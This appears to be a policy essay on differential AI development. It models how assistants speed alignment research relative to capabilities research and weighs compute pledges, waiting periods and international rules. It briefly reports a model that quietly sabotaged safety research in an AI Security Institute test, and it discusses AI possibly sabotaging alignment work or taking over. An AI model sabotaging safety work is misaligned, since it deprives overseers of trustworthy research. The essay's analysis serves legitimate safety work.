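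A company can nominally meet a commitment to spend a set share of its computing power on safety by choosing what counts as safety. If 20% goes to "safety" but half of that is used to make a chatbot follow instructions better, only 10% goes to safety work that doesn't directly improve the product. The company could also give safety teams its oldest processors, or let agents run thousands of experiments whose results nobody reads.

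Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its staff and records, are the natural people to do the checking. METR has done this at Anthropic. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Evaluators who are there to assess safeguards may not have permission to look through the accounts for computing power, as they would need to here.

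### First access for safety teams

A company could instead give each new model to its safety teams some weeks before its capabilities teams get it. This is probably the easiest rule to check, because the company's systems record who used which model and when, and an evaluator can compare those records with a staff list.

A rule that gives safety researchers a head start with a new model can easily achieve little. They might get the model but too little computing power to run many copies of it. They might spend the whole head start testing the model, which the company had to do anyway. And if the model finds a way to speed up the safety team's experiments, capabilities researchers who share the same code will have it the same day.

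Early access also poses a risk to safety researchers, who would be relying on a model that nobody knows well yet. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when some staff began using a model trained for very long tasks, it failed in new ways that the company's tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access and then used what it had learned to build new tests. A model that quietly sabotages safety research, as Mythos 5 sometimes did in the AI Security Institute's test, would do the most damage during these first weeks, so the head start should probably begin with work that people can check easily.

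### Approval before a project starts

Under an approval rule, a capabilities team needs permission before it begins a large project. The company has to decide what counts as a large project (for example, every training run above a certain size) and who can refuse permission.

OpenAI has moved some way toward such rules. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said the company was still working towards full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI also monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes'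 *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

These are worthwhile precautions, but they do little to favor alignment research over capabilities research. A review before staff use determines whether a model is safe enough to use at all. It delays both kinds of research about equally, and once the model passes, capabilities teams can use it as freely as safety teams can, unless the reviewers attach conditions.

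It also matters who makes the final decision. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board provides oversight. The people who can overrule the safety group also have to keep the company competitive. A company could also comply with an approval rule in name only, either by splitting a large project into runs below the threshold or by approving everything. An outside evaluator could start by counting refusals, because a committee that has approved 200 projects out of 200 is probably not preventing much research.

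In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a federal law under which companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either step. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature, but still prefers this approach to trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

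### A wait before a model helps build its successor

Amodei's essay also proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI models to improve the next generation. Companies have done this in small ways for years, such as by having models write code that filters data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should do it. But it is hard to define how much help is too much, so Amodei suggests limiting when models may help instead. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

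Anthropic has adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before using a model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). It did so weeks after saying that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Alignment researchers can therefore use the model immediately, so the wait also gives safety teams first access.

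But the effect on D is small. In the earlier example, C is 2.5 with the strong model and 2.2 with the weaker one. Suppose a company trains a new model every 90 days and its capabilities teams use the weaker one while they wait. A 14-day wait lowers the average C to 2.45 and raises D from 0.64 to 0.65. A 60-day wait raises D to 0.70.

Two groups have used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development to estimate how much delay the wait would cause. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence. Lifland, who works at the project, estimated the delay to earlier milestones.

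| Measure | AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months later* | 3.5 to 5 months later* | 126 days later |

*Lifland's figures in this row are for a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Amodei hoped in his first essay that pacing might provide "an extra year or two", but Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement.

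A company could easily avoid that last condition. It might release many small updates, none significantly more capable than the one before, or start the waiting period with an early version of a model and keep training it. It might also have the new model write training examples for an older one, which isn't subject to the wait, and let capabilities teams use the older model. Access records wouldn't be enough to check for this, because an evaluator would need to track what the new model produced and where it went.

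Critics disagree about whether a 14-day wait is worth having. Häggström calculates that if we are six model generations away from losing control, the waits would add at most 84 days in total, and he considers the offer badly inadequate. Lifland wants a much longer wait but calls this one "non-negligible", and sees value in a company practising the technique.

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Amodei called this delay of at least six weeks very substantial, and the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Pausing one training run has little effect when the rest of the research continues. Lifland sees more promise in capping the computing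 power that companies may use for AI research. Such a cap would also slow alignment research unless it exempted that work, and someone would then have to decide which research qualifies for the exemption.

### What rivals do

Anthropic's wait is much shorter than the one its chief executive recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. A company might hesitate to wait longer on its own because of how far it could fall behind. If Gould and Bostock's figure above holds for a single company, a 60-day wait would eventually put it about four months behind where it would have been, and Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

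Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes independently, distinguishes two options a company has on its own. It can burn a lead, which means slowing down only as far as it can without falling behind. Or it can drop out of the race, which frees more of its resources for safety research but leaves the danger from the companies that stay in. The size of the lead limits the benefit of the first option, and CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month.

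Carlsmith also argues that the incentives may be less bad than people assume. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, the chance of extinction is 50%, and if the other does, it is 60%. If both go slowly, it is 10%. When the other country is certain to rush, you have reason to rush too. But when it holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, which is hardly worth it, so each side would prefer to go slowly as long as the other does.

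By this reasoning, a company should at least promise to adopt the longer wait if its rivals do. The argument fails if a rival doesn't believe in the danger. In June 2026 the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Stokel-Walker that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, because Elon Musk would never agree to one. By September, Musk and Altman had both responded favourably to Amodei's first essay, but a favourable response doesn't commit anyone to act.

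Amodei gives another reason for acting first. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. A rule about internal use also spreads less easily than most practices, because recruits and customers can't see whether a company follows it.

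### Rules for everyone

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. These tools would make it possible to slow down, but the signatories may not want to slow down by much. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes a signatory who says that most of the signatories they know have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. So even if they succeeded, C would probably keep rising, but more slowly than it otherwise would.

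Lifland thinks much more is necessary. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries probably have to agree to slow down. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an agreement.

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* comes closest to applying the idea of a differential to whole countries. It proposes giving an international project a monopoly only on training runs that exceed a set amount of computing power and are meant to produce a dangerous ability, whereas most such plans would give the project control of all frontier development. The main dangerous ability is automating AI research or chip design, which the paper's author expects would make progress too fast for anyone to handle. Companies could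 still train large models for other purposes and profit from them.

The project or its member governments would also pay for abilities that help people cope with rapid change, such as forecasting, policy analysis and finding agreements that benefit both sides. They could offer grants and prizes, or promise in advance to buy access to a system that reaches a certain standard.

The author thinks countries could enforce this without an exact definition of the forbidden abilities, just as they prosecute financial fraud without listing every form of it. Only a handful of companies can afford such large training runs, so inspectors could test the models regularly during training or work inside the companies. But the author concedes that third parties might fine-tune a permitted model to give it forbidden abilities. A reader also doubted that anyone could clearly define what counts as automating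 AI research.

The proposal would probably also forbid good alignment assistants outside the international project, because alignment and capabilities research require such similar skills. Only the project would then have the best alignment assistants, and independent researchers would have to use forecasting tools and weaker models. The project could give them access, but it would need to check what they used the assistants for, which Anthropic already finds difficult with its customers.

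Any rule that binds everyone gives someone a lot of power. Forethought's author hopes to limit this by keeping the monopoly narrow, and argues that automated AI research would itself concentrate power by turning a small lead into a decisive one. Carlsmith worries that international restraint tends to centralise AI development, and that careless versions could help authoritarian governments catch up or pull ahead. A company's restraint on itself carries less risk of concentrating power.

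Companies may also write the rules to suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. A wait of equal length for every company would tend to keep them in their current order. This is a good reason for someone other than the leader to set the length of the wait and check the logs, but not a reason to reject the wait.

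## How large must the differential be to matter?

D must be at least as large as the alignment work still needed divided by the time left before dangerous capability arrives, with both measured at the pace of people working without AI. Nobody knows either quantity, but a simple model can still show which interventions change the outcome most. With the invented numbers below, an ordinary assistant leaves alignment research further behind than no assistant would, and training plus refusals only brings it roughly back to where it would be with no assistant.

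### An illustrative model

Suppose alignment research needs nine more years of work at human pace, and a dangerous capability is six years away at human pace. Alignment researchers do D × 6 years' worth of work before the capability arrives, so D must be at least 9/6 = 1.5 for them to finish in time. Without an assistant, D is 1, and they finish six of the nine years' worth of work.

Now suppose an assistant takes over a fraction *f* of the work and does it *k* times as fast as people, who do the rest at their old pace. A year's work then takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*k* years, which gives

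speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

Let *k* be 10 in both fields, and let the assistant take over 50% of alignment work and 80% of capabilities work. The size of this gap is a guess, but many people expect a gap in this direction. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), for example, warns that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure.

| Case | S | C | D | Capability arrives after | Alignment work done by then (9 years needed) |
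|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 years | 6.0 years |
| Ordinary assistant | 1.82 | 3.57 | 0.51 | 1.7 years | 3.1 years |
| Assistant trained to do 70% of alignment work | 2.70 | 3.57 | 0.76 | 1.7 years | 4.5 years |
| Trained assistant, plus refusals | 2.70 | 2.80 | 0.97 | 2.1 years | 5.8 years |

The last row assumes that refusals deny the assistant to the people who do 30% of the world's capabilities work, and that these people have no substitute. Everyone else keeps their speedup of 3.57, so the average is 0.7 × 3.57 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.8. This assumption is generous, because refusals don't affect the developers' own staff. If outsiders do only 10% of the work, C is 3.31 and D is 0.82.

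Refusals would do more if they stopped everyone from using the assistant for a step that every capabilities project needs. If that step made up 30% of each project, the project would have to wait for people to do it, so C would fall to 2.0 and D would rise to 1.34. But every developer would have to apply the refusal to its own use of the assistant.

Training alone could reach the target only if it enabled the assistant to do a very large share of alignment work. With C at 3.57, D reaches 1.5 when that share is 90%. With the refusals in the table, 85% is enough.

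### The work that people still have to do

As assistants get faster, the speedups depend more and more on the tasks they can't do. If *k* were unlimited, the trained assistant would give S = 1/0.3 = 3.3 and C = 1/0.2 = 5, and D would fall from 0.76 to 0.67. In this limit, D is the share of capabilities work that still needs people divided by the share of alignment work that does. Cheaper and faster copies of the same assistant therefore make D slightly worse.

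*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds a fuller model on the same logic. It separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work it does per unit of computing power. In the model, progress on work per unit of computing power alone eventually stalls. Tadepalli estimates from METR's tasks, which are mostly software, that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people.

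If that happened equally in both fields, D would rise from 0.76 to 0.83. But suppose the next doubling removes 60% of the human work in capabilities research and only 30% in alignment research, where fewer tasks resemble METR's. D would then fall to 0.60. Since horizons double within months, a developer would have to keep training the assistant on alignment work to hold D steady.

My formula for the speedup also assumes that doing more of one task never makes up for doing less of another. Tadepalli's baseline allows some substitution between tasks. This raises both speedups, but the increase is much larger for the field with less human work left. With unlimited AI labour, D would then approach 0.35 instead of 0.67.

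### Moving labour instead of training the assistant

A developer can also leave the assistant as it is and change what it works on. Suppose the developer gives 10% of its AI labour to alignment and 90% to capabilities, and then moves to 30% and 70%. Alignment gets three times as much labour as before, and capabilities gets seven ninths as much. If output is proportional to labour, the ratio of alignment output to capabilities output rises by a factor of 3 ÷ (7/9) = 3.9. If output grows with the square root of labour, because many copies of a model duplicate one another's work, the factor is 2.0.

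Both factors are larger than the 1.5 by which training multiplied D in the table. Reallocation also needs no new technique, so it has no spillover and rivals have nothing to copy.

But these factors hold only if AI labour can do the whole job. In the model above, extra copies speed up only the part of the work that the assistant can do. Tripling the copies working on alignment raises *k* for alignment from 10 to 30 and lowers *k* for capabilities to 7.8. For the trained assistant, S then rises from 2.7 to 3.1 and C falls from 3.6 to 3.3, so D rises from 0.76 to 0.94, a factor of only 1.24. The factor is 1.15 for the untrained assistant and 1.9 for one that can do 95% of alignment work. So reallocating AI labour helps mainly after training has made the assistant good at most of the job, and until then the developer has to move people too.

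The gain also shrinks when other developers don't follow. The next table assumes that developers are equally large, start from the same 10:90 split, and share their alignment results.

| Who moves to 30:70 | Output proportional to labour | Output grows with square root of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| One of three | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| One of ten | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Even these figures overstate what a lone developer can achieve, because they average the pace of capabilities research over all the companies. If the date the dangerous capability arrives depends only on the fastest company, and that company hasn't trained its assistants this way, the date doesn't change. One company of three then achieves a factor of 1.7 or 1.2, all from the extra alignment research. If the fastest company also ignores the others' alignment results, the factor is 1 for the first system with the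 dangerous capability.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar result in a model of the race itself, where three companies choose how much computing power to use for capabilities research while competing for a commercial prize. The model starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so its results illustrate a scenario and are not estimates. When one company almost stops its capabilities research, the others reduce the share of their computing power used for it only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

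In Gan's scenario, doubling the productivity of safety research reduces risk more than quintupling its share of computing power. If every company raises that share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. If safety research becomes twice as productive and the share stays at 5%, the chance falls to 44%. The model's assumption of steeply diminishing returns to computing power explains the difference. The result supports training AI assistants to help safety research if, as assumed in the scenario, the training doesn't also help capabilities research.

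In both cases the companies respond to the lower danger by racing faster. When safety research becomes 1.25, 1.5 or 2 times as productive, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. My simple model leaves out this response and keeps C at 3.57 however safe people feel.

### Changing the assumptions

The case of the trained assistant without refusals, where D is 0.76, is sensitive to several assumptions.

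| Assumption | D |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.76 |
| Spillover of 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Spillover of 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Spillover of 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Rivals with half of capabilities research copy the technique | 0.61 |
| Everyone copies the technique | 0.51 |
| The training's advantage lasts six months | 0.58 |
| 40% of alignment results are unsound | 0.45 |
| Computing power limits capabilities research to a doubling | 1.35 |
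| Computing power limits both fields to a doubling | 1.00 |

The training raised the assistant's share of alignment work by 20 percentage points. With a spillover of 0.5, its share of capabilities work rises by 10 points, from 80% to 90%, and C rises from 3.57 to 5.26. This cancels the whole gain, because so little human work is left in capabilities research that 10 points cut the time it takes by a third, as 20 points did for alignment research. A spillover above about 0.5 makes D worse than before the training, and the spillover from checkable alignment tasks is probably higher than that.

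**Copying.** A technique that improves an assistant at alignment work may also improve it at capabilities work if someone trains it on capabilities tasks instead. Suppose doing so also raises the assistant's share of capabilities work from 80% to 90%. If rivals who do half the world's capabilities research use the technique, average C is 4.4 and D is 0.61. If the developer's own capabilities teams and everyone else use it too, D returns to 0.51. Keeping the technique secret delays this but also prevents other companies' alignment teams from using it.

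Copying can sometimes help, though. In Gan's model, if every company published its capabilities findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow down to the pace they would have agreed on together. But it would be rash to rely on this effect, because real companies publish late and keep their best findings to themselves, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

**Duration.** If the training's advantage disappears after six months, alignment researchers gain less than half a year's worth of work from it, compared with a year and a half if it lasts until the capability arrives. When those six months fall also matters. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a company should insert a year of extra safety research into an 18-month run-up to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. If safety knowledge keeps its value, the best time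 is at the start, because the knowledge then protects every later model. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best time is about nine months in, but waiting until then only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 27%. A short-lived advantage is therefore probably worth using early, unless most of what alignment researchers learn from today's models will be useless on later ones.

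A temporary burst of capabilities research would be more dangerous. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect AI to help much more with some parts of model development than with others. This could produce growth spurts that stall when the other parts become the bottleneck. In the illustrative model, six months of capabilities research at ten times human pace would use up five of the six remaining years. Alignment researchers working at 2.7 times human pace would do 1.35 years' worth of work in that time. Averaging D over several years could hide such a spurt.

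**Quality.** Counting research in years treats every year of work as interchangeable. Tadepalli criticizes models of AI progress for this, because they imply that enough first-year students can always replace one Alec Radford, the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Alignment may depend even more on a few very good ideas. If two of the nine years consist of work that only the best people can do, and the assistant doesn't help them, they need two calendar years, but an assistant with C = 3.57 leaves them only 1.7. They would have enough time if C were below 3, but raising S for the rest of the field wouldn't help.

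Unsound results are easier to add to the model. If 40% of the assistant's alignment results are wrong and other researchers discard them, effective S falls by 40% and D falls to 0.45. Reducing the unsound share to 10% would raise D to 0.68, about the same proportional improvement as the original training achieved. This reduction might also have less spillover, since capabilities researchers already catch many bad results with a quick test.

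**A shortage of computing power** is the one change in the table that helps. Capabilities researchers need large experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training of its products. If the shortage kept C from exceeding 2, the trained assistant would give a D of 1.35.

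The evidence for such a limit is mixed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that research labour and computing power can largely replace each other in one model, but hardly at all in another that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. Anthropic's pace recently doubled without an obvious shortage of computing power, which suggests that any limit is above 2. Alignment researchers who need to experiment on the largest models would face the same limit, and if it held both fields to a doubling, D would be 1.

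### The safety tax

So far we have used the model to ask how large D must be for a fixed amount of alignment work. We can also fix D and ask what share of the world's research must go to alignment. People often call the resources needed to make a technology safe its *safety tax*. The essay *safety tax functions* points out that this sounds like a permanent charge, whereas "solving" alignment sounds like a job that ends. It reconciles the two by letting the tax vary with how capable the technology is.

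A higher D lowers the tax. Suppose 10% of research labour, human and AI together, now goes to alignment, and that the nine-year and six-year figures assume this split. The next table shows what share would have to go to alignment for the work to be finished in time.

| Case | D | Share needed if output is proportional to labour | Share needed if output grows with square root of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
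| No assistant | 1 | 14% | 20% |
| Ordinary assistant | 0.51 | 25% | 49% |
| Trained assistant | 0.76 | 18% | 30% |
| Trained assistant, plus refusals | 0.97 | 15% | 21% |
| Target reached | 1.5 | 10% | 10% |

This makes training look much more useful than in the first table, where it left alignment four and a half years short. Training could reduce the necessary share from about half of all research to less than a third. Companies and governments might agree to the smaller share but not the larger one.

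A companion essay on AI argues that the tax rises and then falls as AI becomes more capable. The tax is low for systems about as smart as people because they have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. It is highest for mildly or moderately superhuman systems. It falls again for systems far beyond people, because earlier systems may by then have worked out most of the theory of how to align them. The essay makes this argument without much confidence, and a commenter doubted that superhuman systems would be good at philosophy unless someone made them so.

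The same essay predicts that automation will be most uneven around the peak. Before then, AI speeds everything up only modestly, so no field can get very far ahead. Much later, AI can do any kind of research well, and people can choose how to divide its work among fields. In between, AI might be superhuman at capabilities research, where good metrics are easy to design, while still weak at alignment. If this is right, D would be lowest when the tax is highest.

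In that case, an average D of 1.5 might not be enough. Suppose the first four of the six years of capabilities progress require three years of alignment work, and the last two require six. With a constant D of 1.5, alignment researchers do six years of work in the first stretch and three in the second, and the early surplus covers the later shortfall. But if much of the later work has to be done on the later models themselves, the surplus doesn't help, and D has to be 3 in the second stretch. A developer who measured D on today's models would learn little about whether it will be high enough in that second stretch.

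### When assistants are useful but not yet dangerous

Carlsmith describes the problem as two feedback loops. In one, AI labour makes AI more capable, which improves the AI labour. In the other, AI labour that people can safely use makes it safe to use more capable AI. Safety can keep up with capability if the second loop outpaces the first or restrains it. In this model, that means raising S or lowering C.

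Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI can radically improve safety but can't disempower humanity, given people's precautions. The range may be short. If it covers two years of progress at human pace, then at a C of 3.57 the world would pass through it in less than seven months. The alignment work done in that time is D times the range's width, or one year's worth with the ordinary assistant and one and a half years' worth with the trained one.

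Slowing down inside the range would achieve more. If developers halved C there, they would have 13 months, and the trained assistant would do three years' worth of alignment work. The extra seven months or so would use up most of the lead over the nearest rival country, which Gan, citing the AI Futures Project, puts at four to eight months. In the same scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of the run-up, so a developer that waited until the danger was obvious would have very little time to slow down.

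If people can manage only a limited amount of restraint, Carlsmith thinks there is a case for saving it for this range, because a pause is more valuable when AI can do a lot of safety work during it. But Carlsmith also notes that earlier restraint might make later restraint easier by giving people practice, and that a plan to race to the edge and then brake gives people reason to doubt that anyone will brake.

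There may be no such range. By the time AI can radically improve safety, it may already be able to take over. Or AI may be capable of the safety work, but people may fail to get it from the AI because they can't judge the results or because the AI sabotages the work. Some people think human researchers must make a radical advance in alignment before AI labour is any use. If they are right, S stays at 1 for the work that matters while C is 3.57, so D is 0.28. Training the assistant on other alignment tasks would not change D, and only slower capabilities research would raise it.

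### Is a small improvement worth having?

Small improvements could matter because nobody knows that the requirement is nine years. If it is two years, the ordinary assistant is already good enough. If it is 90 years, even an assistant that did all alignment work ten times as fast as people would fall short, with a D of only 2.8, or 17 years' worth of work. Training that raises D from 0.51 to 0.76 changes the outcome only if the requirement is between 3.1 and 4.5 years.

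That target is worth aiming at, even though it sounds narrow. Suppose the requirement is between one and 1,000 years, and each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000) is equally likely. It then has about a 6% chance of falling between 3.1 and 4.5 years. Cutting the chance of a catastrophe by six percentage points would be an enormous return for a training programme. On the same assumptions, raising D by just 5% would cut it by about 0.7 of a point. In the model, an improvement can be valuable even if D doesn't reach 1.5, or even 1.

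Gan's scenario has no threshold, because each bit of safety knowledge reduces the danger of every later model. In that scenario, making safety research 25% more productive cuts the chance of catastrophe by nine points, even after the companies respond by racing faster. Small improvements also multiply each other's effects. A trained assistant with refusals gives a D of 0.97. If every developer also moved its people and AI labour from 10:90 to 30:70, the square-root factor of 2.0 would have the same effect as raising D to 1.9, above the target.

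The case against holds even if the requirement isn't huge, because a developer can't tell a small improvement from a small deterioration. If the ordinary assistant does 85% of capabilities work instead of the assumed 80%, D after training is 0.64 instead of 0.76, and nobody can measure such shares to within five points. Spillover is just as uncertain, and it determines whether the training helps. A developer that expected none and got 0.5 would end up with the D it started with, but the dangerous capability would arrive after 1.1 years instead of 1.7. Its effort would have lost it more than six months and the work people could have done in that time.

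This objection is much stronger against training than against reallocation or slower capabilities research. Moving labour to alignment might achieve little, but it seems unlikely to speed up capabilities research by much unless the alignment results turn out to be useful there. A developer that wants a small but fairly safe improvement should probably start with reallocation and train the assistant on a new set of alignment tasks only after a small trial has shown that spillover is well below 0.5.
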